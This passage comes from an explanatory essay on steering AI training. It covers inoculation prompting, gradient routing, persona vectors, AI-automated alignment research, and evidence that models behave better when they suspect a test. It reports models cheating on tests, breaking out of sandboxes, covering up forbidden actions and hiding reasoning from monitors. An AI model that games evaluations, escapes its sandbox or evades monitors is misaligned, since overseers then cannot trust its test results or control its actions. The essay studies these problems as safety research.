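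These results partly support the comparison with breeding, since selection on one trait can change another. In terms of the two-trait equations, cheating and sabotage are positively correlated in Anthropic's model and much more weakly correlated in some others. The comparison fails when it comes to instructions, because a breeder has to accept whatever correlations the animals' genes produce, whereas Anthropic weakened one by rewriting a sentence. The reward and the rewarded behaviour were almost the same under both versions of the instructions, yet the resulting models were very different. This supports the premise that a score doesn't determine a motive, but not the conclusion that developers have no other way to influence the motive.

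### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

Changing the instructions also has a more general use, called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues address the common problem of training data that mix useful and unwanted behaviour. For example, a set of programs may teach good coding but also include solutions that work only for the tests. Cleaning the data can be too expensive, so the researchers instead add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, train on the data as they are, and remove the instruction when people use the model.

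We can see why this might work from the slope of the error. Suppose the model gives probability $p$ to the token that the training example contains. The error is $L = -\log p$, and its slope with respect to the model's internal score for that token, $z$, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

Training therefore pushes the score up in proportion to $1-p$. If the model would produce a test-only solution with probability 0.05, the push at a decisive token is 0.95. If an instruction asking for such a solution raises the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05. The instruction already makes the behaviour likely, so training puts little pressure on the model to change what it does without the instruction.

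On this account, instructions that bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly should inoculate better, and Wichers and colleagues found that they do. In the four settings they tried, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the useful skill. But developers need to know what is wrong with their data. If they don't realise that some solutions work only for the tests, for example, they won't think to ask for such solutions.

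In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the model kept cheating and only the spread to other behaviour stopped. Neither result has a good counterpart in evolution. The closest comparison might be an actor who is told to play a villain and so learns the part without becoming one.

### Guiding learning inside the network

Gradient descent normally lets every example change every weight. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, restricts this. Developers label some of the data and set aside part of the network. When the model trains on a labelled example, they let only the weights in that part change, so whatever the model learns from the example is stored there. They can later delete that part.

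Developers who filter dangerous material out of the training data will never find all of it. Gradient routing handles missed examples better because the push on the network is again $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the right token. Once the part of the network set aside for a topic has learned it, that part also helps to predict unlabelled text on the topic. If it raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and much of the remaining learning tends to happen in that same part.

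Igor Shilov and colleagues tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), where they tried to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, their method removed more biology than data filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. The removal was also hard to undo. Retraining the model to restore its biology took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

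In 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a related method, modular pretraining, which puts knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses into separate modules. Developers can switch each module on or off, so they could in principle give a vetted laboratory access to knowledge withheld from other customers.

Knowledge is easier to isolate than motives because people can label a text about viruses by reading it, but they can't tell by reading an answer whether the model gave it to please the grader. Cloud and colleagues separated two goals in a simple game where an agent moved around a grid, even though they labelled only some of the attempts. But they could define each goal by a square on the grid, and developers have no such simple definition of honesty.

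In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues described another approach, which adjusts a model's traits. They compared a model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) when it was flattering a user and when it wasn't. The average difference gave them a direction associated with flattery. Adding this direction to the activations made the model flatter people more, and subtracting it reduced the flattery.

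Developers can add the flattery direction while training a model on data that might teach flattery, then remove it after training. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. Subtracting the direction from a finished model also reduced the trait, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge much more than adding the direction during training did. The researchers tested a few traits they had chosen in advance, using models with seven or eight billion weights.

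In a 2025 paper on concept ablation fine-tuning, Helena Casademunt and colleagues found directions inside a model that corresponded to unwanted concepts. They deleted these throughout training, so the model had to learn its task without using those directions. They tested the method on models trained to write insecure code, since this training can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. The method cut misaligned answers by a factor of ten without harming performance on the training task.

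All these methods guide variation in a way that neither natural selection nor a breeder can. To do the same, a breeder would have to decide in advance which genes each generation's experience could affect. The methods therefore weaken any argument that training must be uncontrollable because evolution was. But most are small demonstrations, and each depends on someone knowing which topic, trait or concept to look for.

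### Letting AI choose the training

AI systems can now search for training methods themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built from Claude Opus 4.8, each given a fault to fix in another model, such as deception or flattery. An agent reads the literature, proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes and measures the result on several safety benchmarks. It then tries to improve the method while keeping the model's general abilities largely intact.

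The researchers repeated this for ten faults. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, didn't find methods as good as the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no difference, perhaps because the language model had already learned most of what the researchers knew.

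This looks like a success for the breeder scenario, with an unusual division of labour. AI agents guided the variation, and people set the selection criterion by choosing the benchmarks. The result can be reconciled with Anthropic's finding that training on cases like the test carries over poorly. Chen and colleagues examined whether a fix for deception reduces deception in other tests, while in its broader audit Anthropic examined the harder question of whether a fix for blackmail and similar acts reduces other kinds of misbehaviour.

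The word "well-characterized" in the title also matters, because all ten faults already had public tests. If nobody had learned to measure a fault, the agents would have no target to optimize for, and the misspecified-target problem in Lo and Zhao's model suggests that a faster search wouldn't help.

### Do models behave well because they suspect a test?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests, and some behaviour in tests has improved a lot. Anthropic measured how often its models used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. The rate was 39% for Claude Mythos 5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from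 both OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Taken at face value, this favours Boudry and Friederich. The developers trained against a fault they had seen, and later models had less of it, as with successive generations of a domesticated animal. But suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a separate UK AI Security Institute test of a pre-release version. In 96% of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

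How much could suspicion distort the results? Let $a$ be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, and let $m_s$ and $m_u$ be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and doesn't. The measured rate is

$$m = a\,m_s + (1-a)\,m_u$$

In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, so $m_s = 0$. If Mythos 5 was never suspicious, and Mythos 5.2 misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 when it wasn't suspicious, then $m_u$ stayed at 39%. Suspicion in 92% of cases would then be enough to lower the measured rate to 3.1%, with no improvement in real use. In the best case, suspicion doesn't affect behaviour, and the whole fall is genuine.

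We can't put the 96% directly into this formula, because it comes from a different test and because a model can consider a possibility without believing it. Opus 5.5's results also give some reason to think that much of the improvement is real, since it voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but did almost as well in the sandbox. This evidence would be stronger if we knew that models voice all their suspicions.

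Golechha and colleagues tried to measure directly how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. They took an Olmo model that had learned to cheat and gave it various opening instructions before the misalignment tests. Instructions implying that it was in a test reduced misbehaviour more than instructions to behave well did. In one test, the model sometimes wrote that someone was evaluating it, and it behaved well every time it wrote this. The same instructions slightly increased misbehaviour in a model that hadn't learned to cheat. The samples were small, and the researchers aren't confident in the effect.

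Another way is to change the activations behind the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the AI researcher Neel Nanda describes Anthropic's attempt to do this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations that corresponded to this suspicion and suppressed them, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly, but not entirely, on recognising the test.

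Training on artificial scenarios may teach a model to recognise them, which is another reason to prefer the training on advice. As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Those models couldn't have read about it, but they could still have noticed that it was contrived.

This evidence most resembles the Avida experiment, in which programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. Unlike those programs, a language model has a concept of a test, so it could behave differently in its first test, without generations of selection for doing so.

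Suspicion also makes motives harder to infer. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of the evaluation group Apollo Research says current models seem mostly to seek rewards and please graders rather than plot towards a lasting goal. But a model with a lasting goal might behave the same way during tests, since passing them would help it. He expects this ambiguity to matter more as companies train models on much longer tasks.

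Investigators may soon be unable to tell what a model was doing by reading its reasoning. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was doing internally when it acted.

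Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that read activations directly. Such a monitor could detect a plan to cheat that the model never writes down. But developers would have to be careful about penalizing a model in training based on the monitor's readings, because that could teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect, just as Google's penalty taught a model to cheat without mentioning it.
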